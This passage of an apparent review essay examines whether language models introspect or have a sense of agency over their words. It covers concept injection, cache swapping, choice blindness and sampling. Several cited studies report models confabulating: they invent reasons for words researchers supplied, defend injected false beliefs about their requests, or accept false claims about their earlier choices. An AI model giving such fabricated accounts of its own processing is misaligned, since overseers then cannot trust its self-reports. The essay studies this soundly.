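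Some of the apparent detection in these large models comes from a bias towards answering "yes". At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. In the current version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald explain why their earlier analysis of this result was incomplete. They now rely on the layers where Qwen reports injections in itself more often than in another model. Even at those layers, at one setting, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

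### Training a model to notice

Models detect injected concepts far more often when researchers train them to do so. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. Training raised the detection rate of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 0.6 to 85.5 per cent. The best model, with 32 billion weights, detected 95.5 per cent of injections and named the concept 71 per cent of the time. None of the seven reported an injection when there was none.

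The models learned a narrow skill. Rivera and Africa used other methods to compute patterns for the same concepts and made them equally strong. One trained model detected most of the patterns that resembled those used in training, but almost none of the others. It had learned to recognise features left by one procedure, much as Claude Opus 4.5 identified a message by the tag that the experimenters' software had added.

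Noticing an injection also did not help the models resist it. When Rivera and Africa injected patterns that favoured wrong answers to factual questions, the trained models gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the untrained ones. The training may partly explain this result, because it damaged other abilities. One model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 83 to 13 per cent. Wang and colleagues similarly found that recognising a prefill was almost unrelated to resisting it.

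### Whether this is only anomaly detection

Sceptics can explain most of these results without introspection. On their view, an injection disturbs the network, the disturbance makes certain answers more likely, and the model describes the disturbance in words it learned from people. Opus 4.1 described one injection as "like a gentle intrusion or a whisper", but nothing in the experiment supports that description, because researchers can check only the "yes" and the name of the concept.

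In small models, even a "yes" may not be evidence that the model detected an injection. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that Llama 3.1 8B seemed to detect some injections with 97 per cent accuracy. But the same injections also made it more inclined, by an equal amount, to say that people can breathe underwater without equipment. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same bias towards "yes" in small models.

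A bias towards answering "yes" cannot help a model say *where* an injection occurred. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the same small model picked the right sentence up to 88 per cent of the time. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) let three models choose among ten positions or answer "none". Using the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, they found that the models chose the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of injected trials on average. When random patterns of the same size were injected instead, accuracy fell below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so the models were not just responding to the size of the disturbance. However, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out about such controls in general, two patterns of equal size can damage the network's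 computation to different degrees.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make the best case for the sceptics. In the usual experiment, the injection is the only unusual thing that happens, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic, but left the activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported injections in these trials too. When the models could choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and neither, they could not reliably tell the first two apart.

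This shows that these two models cannot tell what caused the disturbance, but they may still detect one, since being told to obsess about a topic presumably also changes a network's internal state. A man who feels strange but cannot tell whether a drug or a fever is the cause has still noticed something about himself. Zou and colleagues similarly argue that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection.

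Singh and colleagues also make an argument about the fourth criterion. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number inside it exceeded a threshold. Its reports would be accurate, grounded and internal, but it would not represent anything about itself. Better detection scores cannot rule out that a language model works the same way, so researchers have to look at the mechanism. The mechanism that Macar and colleagues found is more elaborate than a single threshold, but many of its gates seem to promote negative answers to questions in general, and nothing about them is obviously specific to the model's own states.

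The sceptical reading therefore fits the evidence on detection well, though even on this reading, models can report a change that appears nowhere in their text. Lindsey summed up his results as "some functional awareness" of internal states in the original 2025 version of his paper, and as "some functional introspective awareness" in the 2026 version. The evidence supports the first phrase, but whether it supports the second depends on how strictly one defines "introspective", which is partly a philosophical question.

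### Real insertions and imagined ones

An experimenter who injects "bread" into a model does what Frith's patient believed Chris was doing. The patient reported an insertion that, as far as anyone can tell, never happened, whereas Claude's usual mistake is to miss a real one. Open models can miss even a disturbance that affects their behaviour. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injecting a state that represents pain changed what a model did but hardly ever led it to report the state more often than in control trials.

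Lindsey had also warned the models about the injections. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injections raised the rate of "yes" from 20 to 42 per cent, but just two of 50 answers showed any sign that it had noticed the concept. Patients usually have no such warning. Swiney and Sousa did warn their participants, most of whom disowned at least one of their own thoughts, whereas Opus 4.1, given a similar warning, disowned nothing in its control trials.

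Patients and models also differ in what they can identify. Frith's patient could quote the thought, "Kill God", but was wrong about where it came from. Qwen was often right that something had come from outside but could not say what it was. Even so, the patient's "Chris" and Qwen's "apple" might have similar origins. López-Silva thinks it possible that a patient names Chris only to explain a thought that felt peculiar. If so, Qwen does something similar when it fills in the missing content with the first word that comes easily.

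## Changing a model's record of what it meant to say

In the detection experiments, researchers warned a model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Lindsey also used concept injection to study whether a model meant to say a word that appears in its own turn. A comparator would answer this question by checking the word against an earlier record of what the model was going to say. If models have anything like a comparator, changing that record should change what they say they meant, even if the text of the conversation stays the same.

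### "Did you mean to say that?"

In the experiment where Claude disowned the word "bread", Lindsey showed the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked what word it thought of. He then filled in a random word as the model's answer and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

Models usually replied that it was an accident. They could have judged this by going back to the sentence about the clock and working out afresh what they would have said, or by consulting the answer, such as "time", that they had been preparing when they first read it. Lindsey describes this prepared answer as an intention, but also allows for something in between, such as a stored interpretation of the sentence.

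To separate these possibilities, Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations for the sentence, before the supplied word. The text did not change, so a model that judged from the text alone should still call the word an accident. A model that used its earlier activations might detect "bread" there and call the word intentional. The pattern suited the test because Lindsey had recorded it just as the model was about to talk about bread.

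He used 50 random pairings of a sentence with a word. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the supplied word less often when he injected the matching concept before the word, and injecting an unrelated concept did not explain the drop. Injecting the matching concept after the word, during the question about whether the model had meant it, did not have a similar effect. So the model's answer depended partly on its activations before the word appeared. Anomaly detection alone may explain the results on injected thoughts, but it does not explain this result, because a disturbance should make the model more likely to disown the word.

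When Opus 4.1 accepted a supplied word, it invented a reason for having thought of the word. In one example, "bread", the reason was bizarre and the model then backed away from it. For another word, it gave a more plausible reason and stuck to it. Lindsey counted both replies as accepting the word.

The injection worked best slightly over halfway through the network. It was not effective about two-thirds of the way through, at the layer where models had been best at detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that models probably have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to observe themselves. A model that is good at noticing injected thoughts may therefore be poor at checking its words against its intentions.

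Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones. The smaller effects are weak evidence, because Lindsey took each model's largest drop across many layers and five injection strengths, and some settings will look effective by chance.

The experiment also had no trials in which the model chose the word itself. The question implies that something went wrong, so a model might apologise for a good answer too. That would not explain why the matching injection reduced the apologies, but without such trials the experiment does not measure how well models tell their own words from supplied ones.

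### An altered intention or an altered sentence

Lindsey injected the concept at the sentence itself, so he may have changed what the model took the sentence to be about rather than what it planned to say. If the model's stored interpretation of the clock sentence now included bread, "bread" would be a sensible response. The model could then accept the word by working out its answer again from that interpretation, without consulting any intention.

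The model could still copy the sentence word for word under this injection, but people can correctly copy a sentence they misunderstand, and perhaps a model can too. The experiment shows that Opus 4.1 did not rely only on the words on the page, but it does not show what kind of earlier state the model consulted.

### Keys and values

G. and Lindsey changed the record in a different way, using Llama-3.1-70B. Their method depends on how a network gets information from earlier in a conversation.

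At each layer, the network computes a key and a value for every token. The key works like a label, and the value holds information for processing later tokens. For each later token, the network computes a query, compares it with the earlier keys, and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best.

Suppose the query is (1, 2) and two earlier tokens have the keys (3, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives scores of 5 and 2. The network raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, so the first token supplies 95 per cent of the information and the second 5 per cent. (Real networks use much longer lists and rescale the scores first.)

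The program stores the keys and values in a cache. When the network computes its next word, everything it can use from earlier tokens comes from this cache. The effects of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' injections remained there after the injections stopped.

Such a cache could support a comparator. Lindsey suggests that in the "bread" experiment, part of the network might form a query from the word that appeared and compare it with keys that represent the word the model was preparing. A good match would count as a sign that the model had meant to say the word.

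### Swapping the cache

G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of requests. In each pair, one request left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other named it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). The requests in a pair had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could replace one request's cache entries with the other's.

Llama was told there was a 50 per cent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. It had to answer the request, check its answer for signs of prefilling, such as an abrupt change of style, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

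In the first test, Llama chose its own food and correctly reported no prefill. G. and Lindsey then replaced the cache entries for the user's words with those from the haggis request, and Llama disowned the opening it had written. The swap caused this error in all eight topics, but only when made at some of the points they tried. Swapping from the first token of the answer worked in only five topics, possibly because an early swap can also affect the rest of the answer.

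In the second test, Llama made the opposite error and accepted supplied words as its own. G. and Lindsey began its answer to the open request with a supplied phrase such as "Haggis is". They used the five topics in which Llama reliably reported short prefills, with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After they swapped in the cache from the matching request, the probability of a report fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements.

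Llama's explanations did not mention anything like this. In one conversation with an unaltered cache, it supported a verdict of "prefilled" by saying that its first sentence seemed "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". Style may have contributed to that verdict, but Llama cannot rely on style alone, because the swap could reverse a verdict without changing the answer's style.

The swap also did not work by making the answer seem more or less surprising. When G. and Lindsey applied only its effect on the activations that track surprise and entropy, the verdict did not change.

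### A check made on demand

The swap still worked when G. and Lindsey made it after Llama had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. By then the network had computed the activations for the answer, and the swap did not change them. Llama therefore seems to compare its answer with the earlier record only when it gives a verdict.

This is compatible with Lindsey's finding that injecting "bread" after the supplied word did not help, because the two experiments altered different parts of the conversation. Both changes came late, but G. and Lindsey changed the stored record of the user's request, while Lindsey's injection affected only the question that came afterwards and left the earlier record intact.

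In theories of movement, the comparator checks each movement as it happens. Llama's check is more like a person answering the question "Did you mean that?" a minute after speaking. In people, this would be a judgment of agency, and a person could make it without having had any feeling of agency while speaking.

### Remembering a different request

G. and Lindsey describe the record as a stored intention, but the swap may have changed Llama's memory of what the user asked rather than its memory of what it meant to say. The replacement entries came from a request that named haggis, so they may have recorded a request to describe haggis. An answer about pizza would then not fit the request, whatever Llama had intended, while "Haggis is" would be a natural way to begin.

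In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) found that altering models' internal states at the prompt changed what they said they had been asked. The models sometimes invented a story to defend the mistake.

There is some evidence that the cache contains a plan as well as the request. When G. and Lindsey gave Llama each open request 50 times, its choices of topic were more concentrated than the base model's in all eight cases. So the chat model tends towards a particular topic before it writes anything. But this does not show that the swap worked by changing that tendency. A better test would use two wordings of the same open request that lead the model to name different favourite foods. If swapping their caches changed the verdict, a false memory of the request could not easily explain it.

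"Intention" may also be too strong a word for the record. The cache for the request is the same every time, but the program draws the answer at random. If the model usually chooses pizza but the draw produces sushi this time, the cache for the request still makes pizza the more likely answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar limit with secret choices in a game. Models could not retrieve a particular choice from their earlier state if nothing had fixed one, but they gave the choice about 99.9 per cent of the probability when their context stated it. The cache for an open request therefore seems to hold a preference rather than a decision, and a model that relied on it might sometimes disown an unusual answer it had freely written.

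### People who defend a choice they did not make

People often fail to notice a mismatch between what they intended and what they got. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the rejected photograph instead.

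Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, or at most 26 per cent if we include those they mentioned only in an interview afterwards. They were no better at noticing swaps between very different faces than between similar ones, but they noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose.

People explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had made. Some praised features that only the wrong face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, although the woman in the wrong photograph looked solemn. These people had kept some trace of their original preference, but it did not lead them to object.

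Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness, and it also occurs with flavours and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), shoppers who tasted jam or smelled tea noticed no more than a third of the swaps. They noticed no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. The two answers were swapped 200 times, and people noticed only 9 per cent of the swaps. Wu cites pupil measurements suggesting that some people who say nothing may still have registered the change.

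These results do not refute the comparator account of movement. An intention to move a hand specifies where the hand should go, but an intention to choose a face may specify little more than "that one". A comparator cannot detect a mismatch in details that the brain never recorded. Johansson and colleagues suggest using choice blindness to estimate how much detail people's decisions contain.

Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models by calmly telling each that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in 4.1 to 33 per cent. The models had an advantage over people because their earlier choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When the earlier turn contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. It seems to have relied on its written reasons to remember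 what it had preferred.

Models also produce excuses for words they did not choose. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" with an odd word while 19 open models were writing their answers. The surprise of the next few tokens rose in all 19, but the models mentioned a switched word in fewer than 0.1 per cent of replies. One model explained a stray "scarf" by saying it had been trying to be playful. Another wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!" instead of "Rowboat", and added, "My mistake!"

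### The nearer match to thought insertion

The experiments differ in whether somebody altered the record of an intention, the outcome, or both.

| Case | Record of the intention | Outcome | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person given the wrong photograph | Unaltered | Altered | Accepts it |
| Claude given "bread" | Unaltered | Altered | Calls it an accident |
| Claude given "bread" after the matching injection | Altered to match | Altered | Accepts it more often |
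| Llama given a prefill and the matching cache | Altered to match | Altered | Accepts it |
| Llama's free answer with a swapped cache | Altered | Unaltered | Attributes the opening to researchers |
| Patient with thought insertion | Unknown | Unaltered | Attributes the thought to someone else |

Accepting a supplied word as one's own is the reverse of thought insertion. Claude's usual reply, that "bread" was an accident, also differs from what patients report, because someone who calls a word an accident admits saying it and denies only that they meant it, as with a slip of the tongue.

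Llama's rejection of an answer it had written freely is closer to thought insertion. It attributed its own words to someone else because researchers had changed an earlier record. The answer did not have to be strange for this to happen, which fits the account of the woman who said her own thoughts might have the same content as the alien ones. If disowning a thought depends on a mismatch with a stored intention, a person can disown an ordinary thought and still recognize a bizarre one as their own.

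The result also bears on Gallagher's objection that nobody can intend a thought without already thinking it. Llama's preference for certain foods exists before it names one, so a system can have something to compare its answer with before the answer exists. That answers the objection for a language model if the record is a plan and not just a memory of the request. The result doesn't show whether the brain stores anything similar before a thought.

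There is no evidence that patients' stored intentions are altered. Frith's theory places the fault in how the brain monitors intentions, and that fault could produce the same denial even if the intentions remained intact. A bias towards answering "not me" could do the same. Llama had also received a warning, unlike most patients.

The evidence from models is limited too. Lindsey asked the question in only one form, and Singh and colleagues point out that people outside Anthropic cannot repeat his experiments on the original model because they lack access to its activations. The cache-swap results come from eight pairs of simple requests and one model released in 2024. Neither G. nor Lindsey tested long tasks in which a model's own words alternate with documents and the output of other programs. In such tasks, a record of what the model meant to say would be more useful and probably harder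 to keep.

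## Whether a system that samples its words can have a sense of agency over them

Even if a model has a stored preference for pizza, whether it writes "pizza" depends partly on chance, because a random draw usually picks each word. *Heads or Tails* (2025) describes the draw as a function of the network's probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1 from outside the network. If a model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.3, the program can assign the numbers up to 0.6 to "tea" and those from 0.6 to 0.9 to "coffee". A random number of 0.73 then makes the next word "coffee".

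This suggests an argument that a model cannot have a correct sense of agency over its words.

1. The network produces only probabilities.
2. A random number from outside the network picks the word.
3. The network then reads the word as part of the text, as it would read a word that a person had typed.
4. So the network did not choose the word, and any sense of having chosen it would be mistaken.

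Keshet (2026) makes a similar argument about moral responsibility in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. Keshet holds that people can be responsible for an act only if they regard it as their own, and that random selection makes a model's output less predictable but doesn't give that output an author.

Random sampling matters less to a model's sense of agency than it seems. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that developers can run the same model without randomness by always taking the most probable word. If chance were the obstacle, this would remove it, but it would be odd for a model to gain a sense of agency because a developer changed a setting. Keshet also accepts that a free action need not be random, as long as the agent acts for reasons and regards the action as its own. The argument therefore depends on whether models do both, with or without random sampling.

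Keshet argues that language models do not have a sense of agency over their words, because those words have meaning only for the people who read them. For example, a model may generate arguments for keeping promises in one conversation and for breaking them in another, without being committed to either view. People are inconsistent too, but they can notice the conflict and give up one of the views.

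Chance also enters human choices. Nerve cells fire somewhat irregularly, and someone who likes tea and coffee about equally may choose either without feeling that something else made the choice. But this noise acts before the brain sends a command, so the brain can copy the command it sends. A language model draws its word at random after the network has finished computing, and nothing in the network registers that "coffee" was chosen until it receives the word as input. This difference makes the third step the strongest part of the argument.

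### How much the draw decides

The random draw matters little when one word is almost certain. G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B's predictions and found a median of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text. Raising *e* to the entropy gives the effective number of options, about 1.02 for the chat answers and 5.7 for the web text. If only two words were possible, an entropy of 0.02 nats would give the likelier one a probability of 99.7 per cent. The draw therefore has almost no effect on about half the words in the model's own answers.

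This comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from authorship, because the web text was also a different kind of writing and had no chat markers around it. In a fairer comparison, chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same questions. For models with about 70 billion weights, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own answers, so other models' answers left them with about 11 to 49 per cent more effective options. Authorship therefore has an effect, but a much smaller one than the first comparison suggests.

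A median also doesn't describe the words at which an answer could go several ways. A single draw between "pizza" and "sushi" can determine what the next 200 words are about. Even at such words, the chat model already favours certain topics before it writes anything, so the draw often makes little difference.

When entropy is low, one word is nearly certain, which answers the objection that chance picks the words. It does not show that the network chooses them as a person does, since a clock's next tick is also fixed without the clock choosing it.

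### What a surprising word does to the next prediction

To find out how a word affects the model's certainty about the next one, G. and Lindsey fixed a text and added a single word from one of 20 positions in the model's ranking. They compared the entropy before the word, *H*, with the entropy after it. The results roughly followed the equation

Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a*(*S* − *H*)/*H* + β,

where *S* is the surprise of the added word and Δ*H* is the change in entropy. The left side is the change in the model's uncertainty as a fraction of what it was before. The fraction on the right measures how much more surprising the word was than the model expected on average. The number *a* sets how strongly the model reacts to this excess, and β is the change that happens even when there is no excess.

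Suppose, using invented values, that *H* is 1 nat, *a* is 0.3 and β is −0.2. After a word with the expected surprise of 1 nat, entropy falls to 0.8 nats. After a word with a surprise of 3 nats, it rises to 1.4. A plausible reason is that an unexpected word makes the kind of text harder to identify, so the model spreads its next prediction over more words. G. and Lindsey say the mechanism is still unclear.

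The value of *a* was similar for the chat model answering a question, the same model reading web text, and the base model reading web text, so the reaction to surprise does not come from post-training. But β was strongly negative in the chat format and close to zero elsewhere, which means that in the chat format the model also becomes more certain after a word that is no more surprising than expected. G. and Lindsey measured this only at the first word of an answer, where uncertainty might fall simply because the answer has begun.

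The equation suggests how a model could react differently to its own text without representing who wrote it. On average, its own words are exactly as surprising as its predictions imply, while another writer's words are usually more surprising and keep raising the entropy.

A plan also affects entropy. G. and Lindsey placed the phrase "Haggis is" after either an open request to think of any food or a request to describe haggis. The chat model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after the open request, where the phrase conflicted with the food the model was likely to choose. The same happened in all eight topics. The phrase was identical in both cases, so an odd style cannot explain the difference. In the base model, entropy was lower after the open request, which makes it less likely that the chat model's entropy was higher just because an open request leaves more to say.

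### Familiar words that the model disowns

If a language model relied on low surprise to judge whether it had written a text, it would claim famous passages as its own. G. (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-70B in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*. The model read well-known texts such as Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence with very low entropy, but the probability that it claimed to have written them was near zero. For its own one-sentence news summaries, the probability was 0.85 to 0.88. Low entropy may contribute to these judgments, but it can't be the only basis for them.

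The model claimed summaries by its base model, which is a different network, about as confidently. It also disowned summaries it had written itself. G. instructed the model to write as one of several characters, then asked it, without those instructions, whether the summaries were its own. It claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05. There were only about 30 summaries per character, but the difference is very large. The model's answers seem to depend on whether the assistant would have written the text rather than on whether the network did.

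### One network and many characters

The simulator view predicts this. According to G. and Lindsey, the writer Janus put it forward in 2022 and Murray Shanahan developed it further. In pretraining, a network learns to continue every kind of text, so it can produce every kind of character and has no identity of its own. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) add in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training brings out and refines one of these characters, the assistant. They compare the network to an actor or an author. An author can have one character truthfully deny writing another's letter, even though the author wrote both the letter and the denial.

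On this view, if the assistant says it meant to write a word, the intention may belong only to the character. *Missing the Subject*, by the philosopher Zakharova, describes Shanahan's version, in which a character can have beliefs and feelings that the network producing it lacks. The best reply is that playing a role can involve real control, as when an actor playing a man who lifts a cup really lifts the cup. Similarly, the assistant's plan is more than part of a story if the activations that represent it also guide the next word.

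G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training moves a network from simulating the assistant towards what they call enacting it. An enacting network would treat the assistant's words as its own actions.

The assistant seems to have a special place among the characters. When Llama played a distinctive character, such as a dragon, G. could best predict which texts it would claim as its own by comparing the character's entropy on a text with the assistant's. G. tried 23 characters as the baseline, and the assistant was among the best three for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. This correlation does not show that the network makes such a comparison.

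How the entropy gap develops in training fits enactment less well. In the open model OLMo, the gap first appeared after training on example answers, and only in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of better and worse answers then extended it beyond that turn. Neither stage trained the model on text it was generating at the time, so the gap developed without feedback from the consequences of the model's own words. G. and Lindsey offer a simpler possibility, that training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, which leads to less surprising words and then to still more confidence.

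Models also had lower entropy on their own text when all were playing pirates. The evidence therefore shows that post-training favours one character, but a simulator that favours one character could produce the same results.

*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) offers another argument for calling a model's words its own. Many of the more striking phrases in the paper's conversations with chatbots could not be found online, so if they are not the model's, it is unclear whose they are. This makes simple copying less likely, but a new phrase need not have an author, since shuffling cards with words on them can also produce new phrases.

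### What a bacterium has that a chatbot lacks

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that language models are autonomous agents, whichever character they play. They set three conditions.

- **Individuality:** an agent produces or maintains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** keeping itself going makes some things good for it and others bad.
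- **Interactional asymmetry:** the agent is the source of what it does, and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings to suit those needs.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions for agency. It builds its own parts, needs the sugar to survive, and moves itself towards it. By contrast, people build and maintain ChatGPT, its goals come from its training, and it does nothing until a prompt arrives. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a model partly meets the last condition. Its output becomes its next input, so it can steer itself to some extent, especially when other software lets it plan and use tools.

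They also acknowledge that philosophers who define the mind by how it processes information can call a language model an agent. Those philosophers would reject the first two conditions because they see them as describing living things rather than agency.

A sense of agency may require less than autonomous agency. A comparator needs a command, a prediction and some feedback, and a system could have all three without keeping itself alive. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that if nothing is good or bad for a system, its outputs are events and not actions. If one accepts their conditions, any sense of agency in such a system would be an illusion, but that would not show that the system lacked one.

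Their claim that a language model's own activity does not directly affect it conflicts with later evidence. Each word the model produces changes its next prediction, and the change depends on how well the word fits its previous prediction. These effects last only as long as the conversation.

### Whether there is a subject to introspect

Zakharova argues that accounts of introspection in language models leave out the one who introspects. Memories, beliefs and intentions connect the stages of a person's life, whereas a chatbot has only a written record of the conversation, and different computers may produce its successive replies. A fictional character's diary may read like introspection even though the character does not exist.

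The cache-swapping experiments are a partial reply, because they changed Llama's verdict by altering stored activations rather than words. This shows that the network's later states depend on earlier ones in ways that aren't visible in the text. But a computer can rebuild those activations from the text, so they are hardly an independent memory. A sense of agency over one word also may not need a subject that lasts longer than the word takes to write.

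Zakharova's second argument would apply even to a momentary subject. Iulia Comsa and Shanahan asked a model to estimate its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, from text it had just written. It often succeeded, since unusual wording suggests a high temperature. Zakharova points out that any reader could make the same estimate about any text. Such an estimate leaves open whether the high setting belongs to the model or to another system, whereas people with a headache don't have to work out whose it is.

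This is a good objection to that experiment, but it does not apply to experiments in which the verdict changed while the text stayed the same. Those raise a different problem, because Llama sometimes accepted words that researchers had supplied as its own. This looks like the kind of misidentification that introspection rules out, according to Shoemaker's principle. A defender of machine introspection can answer that the principle applies to what a person is thinking now, not to who wrote a sentence on a page, which people also get wrong.

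Zakharova argues that monitoring oneself is not enough for introspection. A smart heating system monitors the temperature of each room, adjusts itself and sends reports to its owner's phone, but nobody would say that it introspects. Similarly, if a language model had a comparator, it could check its words, but it would still be an open question whether that check gave it a sense of anything.

### Training a model to report its own probabilities

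A model estimates its sampling temperature from text that anyone can read. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) instead trained models to report facts about their computation that the text does not state. Proprioception is the sense by which people know where their limbs are without looking.

Geiping mainly used a model with 8 billion weights that, in most of its layers, sends each token to a few of 32 small sub-networks called experts. After an ordinary exchange, the model had to answer questions about a word in it, such as which expert had ranked highest for that word at layer 17. Training changes the network, so old answers would soon be wrong. Geiping therefore took the correct answers from the same computation that the model was learning to describe.

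A model could get some answers right by learning which expert usually handles a given word. Geiping therefore compared the trained models with a lookup table that always gave the most common answer for each word and question.

| What the model had to report | Guessing | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest-ranked expert | 3.1% | 19.0% | 70.5% |
| The likeliest next token other than the one that came | under 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
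| The entropy of its prediction | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| The probability of the token that came | 1.0% | 26.3% | 36.1% |

Most of these results are well above the lookup table, so the models learned more than a list of typical answers. They could still have learned to work out the answer from the surrounding text. Ruling this out requires changing the internal state while keeping the text the same. Small rounding differences sometimes do this by changing which of two nearly equal experts ranks first. The models then usually named one of the two, but could only guess which had ranked first. When Geiping changed the routing deliberately, the models did better than chance, except when a random expert replaced the first choice. So they seem to have some access to the routing itself, but not to its finest details.

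Training the model on questions about its predictions did not give it a general ability to notice interference. Before training, it detected no injected concepts and gave no false alarms. Afterwards, it reported 20.6 per cent of injections but gave false alarms 34.9 per cent of the time.

The last row of the table, the probability of the token that appeared, is the most relevant to a comparator because it measures how well the token fitted the model's prediction. A model that could report this probability accurately would have part of what a comparator needs. But the trained model was only modestly better than the lookup table, and it answered when asked, after the exchange was over. Being able to report the probability also does not show that the model uses it to judge who wrote the token.

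Even perfect access to its probabilities would not be enough for the model to determine whether it had produced the word "coffee". A probability of 0.3 would make the word plausible, but the draw could have picked it or a person could have typed it. To distinguish these cases, the network would also need the random number used in the draw. If the program supplied the number 0.73, the network could work out that the draw had picked "coffee", and a typed "bread" would not match. This would be closer to a copy of a motor command than the probabilities are, because it would specify what the system did and not only what it was likely to do. If the program always takes the most probable word, the network would not need the number, but it would need information about that setting.

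### Tracking, control and feeling

Saying that a model has a "sense of agency" over its words can mean that it tracks which words it produced, that it uses this information to control what it does, or that it feels like their author. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

A model's lower entropy on its own answers is imperfect evidence of tracking, because memorised text also has low entropy. Llama's claims of authorship are also evidence of tracking, but they match the assistant's character more closely than the network's history. Geiping's results show that a model can learn to track its predictions, which is different from tracking what the program did with them.

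Control requires more of a model than answering correctly when asked who wrote a text. Li and colleagues designed a number-guessing game in which the model is never asked this question. The instructions describe the game, and the writer of a later message says that they set the number. The model should tell the user to guess if that message is in its own turn, and should guess if the message is in the user's turn.

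Li and colleagues then edited the activations that distinguish the model's turn from the user's. They analysed nine combinations of model and instructions in which the unedited model played according to who had sent the message. In each, at least one edit changed the role the model took in the predicted direction, and none changed it in the opposite direction. This information therefore affects what the models do, but it is about the role label, not about who wrote the message.

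The effect of a word's surprise on entropy is also a kind of control, because the word changes how the model produces the next one. But this effect occurs in base models too, so it does not depend on the model treating the word as its own.

None of these experiments measures the feeling of agency. Li and colleagues set subjective experience aside because no accepted external test for it exists. The feeling also can't be inferred from tracking and control, because people sometimes have both without it. The students at the Ouija board moved the planchette to answers that depended on what they knew, but felt they were only following it.
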